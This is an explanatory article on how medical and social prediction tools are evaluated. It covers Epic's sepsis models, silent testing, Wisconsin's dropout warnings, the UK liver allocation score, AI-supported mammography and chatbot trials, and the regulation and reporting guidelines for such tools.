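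False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that works at one hospital may work badly at the next. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

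### Silent running

Staff at these four health systems were acting on the new version's alerts during the test, which can distort the measured AUC in either direction. A useful alert can lower it by preventing the predicted outcome, as the preventive drug did in the heart attack example. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model based on hospital records. The AUC fell further when doctors treated flagged patients more often and when the treatment worked better, although the model had not changed.

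Alerts can also make a sepsis model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who orders both because of an alert may therefore turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results, but they think the effect was probably small because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

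Neither distortion easily explains the old version's fall from 0.87 to 0.47 in Michigan, because both figures come from the same hospital stays and recorded outcomes.

Hospitals can avoid both problems by running a model silently, which means computing its predictions for current patients without showing them to anyone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with Epic's second version at nine hospitals for nearly six months. These are the results for the largest groups of patients:

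| Type of visit | Visits | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 210 | 0.84 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 |
| All visits | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 |

The AUC was 0.89 overall but much lower for patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases. About 70% of the people without sepsis were never admitted, so most of the comparisons behind the overall AUC are between a patient with sepsis and someone well enough to leave. A doctor on a ward has the harder task of telling apart patients who are all ill. Splitting the results by race would not have revealed this, since the AUC was 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients.

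The overall AUC also depended on the choice of definition. The same predictions scored 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics.

Running a model silently costs little and exposes patients to no new risk, but a hospital has to do it before staff depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already relied on them for patient care. A silent test also can't show whether alerts would help, because nobody receives them.

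### A trial of the first version

The first version of Epic's sepsis model may have helped patients at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, despite its low scores elsewhere. Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) describes a randomised trial that the hospital ran in its emergency department over five months in 2019. Doctors and pharmacists received the alert for one group of patients, while the other group received standard care with the alert hidden. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the model as Epic's.

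The trial included 598 patients. Taj and colleagues report that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. According to the university's headline, the system improves survival, but Hospital Healthcare reports that the difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to determine whether the system reduces deaths.

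Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued that earlier studies had judged the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it. The result supports this, because a model with a poor AUC can still be useful if it prompts a busy team to act sooner. But the trial tested the alert and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it does not show how much the model contributed. A much simpler alert might have done as well. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts, including some without AI, and found that the alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death.

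Hospitals vary widely in how they respond to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A model with a better AUC would have done little for patients there.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's dropout predictions were good, but their benefit is in doubt. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance and race. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two students recall that schools received a list twice a year that marked each pupil green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk.

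Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of state records on more than 200,000 students. About 97% of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk group and about 90% statewide. So the scores sorted students well, although most of the high-risk group still graduated on time.

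To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cutoff for high risk. These students are almost the same, but only those whose predicted chance of graduating falls below the cutoff get the label. If schools give labelled students effective help, a larger share of them should graduate than of those just above the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The result was no clearer for only the schools that actively used the system. This method measures the effect only near the cutoff, so the label may have helped students at much higher risk more, or less.

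Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state did not prescribe how to act on them or systematically record what schools did in response. Without such records, nobody can tell whether schools gave help that didn't work or gave no help at all.

The label could also do harm. Some students told The Markup, a news organisation that investigated the system in 2023, that they found it stigmatising. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, explains that under US civil rights law, a government that treats people differently by race needs a compelling reason and a method closely fitted to it. Preventing dropout might qualify as a reason, but that is hard to argue if the system does not prevent dropout.

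The model was more accurate for students who were not white, but Perdomo and colleagues found that its errors could still lead schools to put white students ahead of others who were equally at risk. The errors could also put better-off students ahead of equally at-risk students who qualified for free or cheaper school lunches.

Perdomo and colleagues also found that a far simpler approach would probably have worked as well. In Wisconsin, where schools are highly segregated, facts about a school and its district predict dropout almost as accurately on their own as when combined with each student's record. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending help to schools like these would reach a group at least as suitable as the one chosen by individual predictions, without labelling any child. The researchers caution that this may not hold in places with a different geography,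 such as New York City.

Randomised trials of similar systems had already given reason for caution. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the systems affected graduation.

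### The UK liver allocation score

Since 2018 the UK's transplant service has used the Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who is offered a liver from a deceased donor. For each patient on the waiting list, the score estimates survival over the next five years with the liver and without it, then subtracts the second from the first. It therefore predicts the benefit of treatment, as many critics of ordinary risk models recommend.

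The five-year limit works against younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 with it. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the liver goes to the older patient.

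Even perfect predictions of five-year survival would not change this, because the problem is the choice of target, as it was with the health-cost algorithm. The problem came to wide public attention in 2023, when the Financial Times reported on a young woman's long wait for a liver. A short horizon can be defended, since predictions decades ahead would be much less certain, and some people would in any case prefer to help whoever is closest to death. But these are judgements about who should come first, which the transplant service can't settle by making the model more accurate.

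### Trials of screening and chatbots

Breast screening provides the strongest favourable evidence. Earlier software for reading mammograms had done well in tests and then failed to help patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram, except those with the highest scores, which two radiologists read.

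In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives and 44% less reading for radiologists. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include tumours that screening missed. In the final results, published in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's own standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. The trial has not shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

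Chatbots for the public scored well when tested alone, but the people using them did not. In a randomised trial reported by Bean and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the chatbots alone.

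Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick out the right answer when a chatbot suggested several. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health could not have detected either problem because it used complete written cases. The three chatbots in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Researchers would have to test that with users too, since the older chatbots already scored almost perfectly on naming conditions.

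Doctors can also do worse with a tool than its average accuracy suggests. In the newsletter article *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, Jan Beger describes a 2026 trial in which 44 physicians trained in using AI worked through cases with AI help. When the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice, the physicians' accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3%, although they were free to ignore the advice.

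In the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, the tools consistently improved the process of care, for example by speeding up antibiotic treatment. In a trial with 22,641 patients, software that reads heart recordings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. The evidence that such tools reduce deaths is weaker: four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. In the only randomised trial designed mainly to measure deaths, the benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk.

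### Is it practical to demand trials?

Trials that measure deaths need many patients. If 10% of people with sepsis die and an alert would reduce this to 9%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group, far more than the 598 at MetroHealth. Randomising doctors or wards instead of patients would require even more.

Collecting 27,000 sepsis cases is feasible for a widely used model. At the rates Wong and colleagues recorded, their four health systems together see roughly 18,700 cases a year, so they could reach that number in about a year and a half. Hospitals already record deaths, which keeps down the cost of following patients. A small company with a tool for a rare disease could not collect cases this quickly.

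A stronger objection is that trials are slow, and models can change before the results are published. The MASAI trial began in 2021, and its main result appeared in 2026. Epic released its second sepsis model the year after MetroHealth published its trial of the first, and hospitals that adjust the second version to their own patients no longer all use the same model. A trial can allow for such changes by comparing care with and without whatever version is current, as long as the researchers record each change. The result then applies to the hospital's way of using such a model, which is closer to what the hospital needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of whether any particular update was an improvement.

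When a trial isn't feasible, a hospital group can introduce a tool in stages and compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting. One US group did this at 19 hospitals with a model that warns when patients on ordinary wards are getting worse. Specialist nurses reviewed the scores remotely. Among patients who triggered an alert, or would have if the system had been running, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where it was running. But hospitals that get a tool early may differ from those that get it late, for instance in staffing. Randomising the order would make the rollout a randomised trial at little extra cost.

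Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a tool is easier but less reliable. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may improve because of the season or other changes in care. Outcomes may also stay the same even when the model is accurate, if doctors do not trust it or have no effective treatment to offer. A hospital that adopts a tool after an unusually bad year will probably see some improvement even if the tool has no effect.

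Comparing patients by how doctors responded to an alert has a different weakness. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, and says that a trial showed TREWS reduced deaths. Taj and colleagues classify the trial as a cohort study because nobody was randomised. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed with patients whose alert went unconfirmed. Clinicians may confirm alerts more readily when patients have clearer symptoms or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

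After adopting a model, a hospital could keep measuring its accuracy by withholding alerts for a hold-out set of patients. Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes harder to justify ethically once the model is part of standard care. They propose estimating what would have happened without the alerts, using separate evidence on how well the treatment works. In simulations, the method recovered the model's true performance scores. It currently handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

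Some failures should be found before anyone plans a trial. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten recent articles on decision tools that use the text of medical records. In some, the developers trained the model on an outcome that did not match the clinical goal, because those were the data they had, and then justified continuing by citing other goals. Hospitals often discover such faults only when they try to put a tool into use, which can protect patients but happens after the money is spent.

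### What regulators and guidelines ask for

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market after the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The law sets this route, which seldom requires a randomised trial. In draft guidance from January 2025, which is not legally binding, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers report performance for subgroups such as age, sex and race, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Since a 2022 change in the law, makers can also get approval in advance for planned updates to a device, so they do not need a new application for each one.

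The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Their makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with performance for specific groups where relevant. They must also check their data for bias and monitor the system in use. The Act sets no minimum score and does not require evidence that patients benefit. These duties were not yet in force for AI in medical devices at the end of 2026. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The EU's separate law on medical devices already requires a clinical evaluation, but this need not include a randomised trial.

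Reporting guidelines have no legal force, though journals can insist on them. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, including its performance in important subgroups and the uncertainty of each result. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed it. Researchers who follow it must disclose a poor result, but it does not define what counts as poor. Randomised trials have a separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, under which researchers should specify the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it.

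PROBAST+AI is for hospitals, regulators and others who need to judge such studies. Its section on testing a model has 18 questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis, and the tool also covers fairness. Moons and colleagues, who describe the use of prediction models in health care as "largely unregulated", designed the questions to reveal whether a reported score is likely to be too high or too low, so a study can get the best possible rating without measuring any effect on patients.
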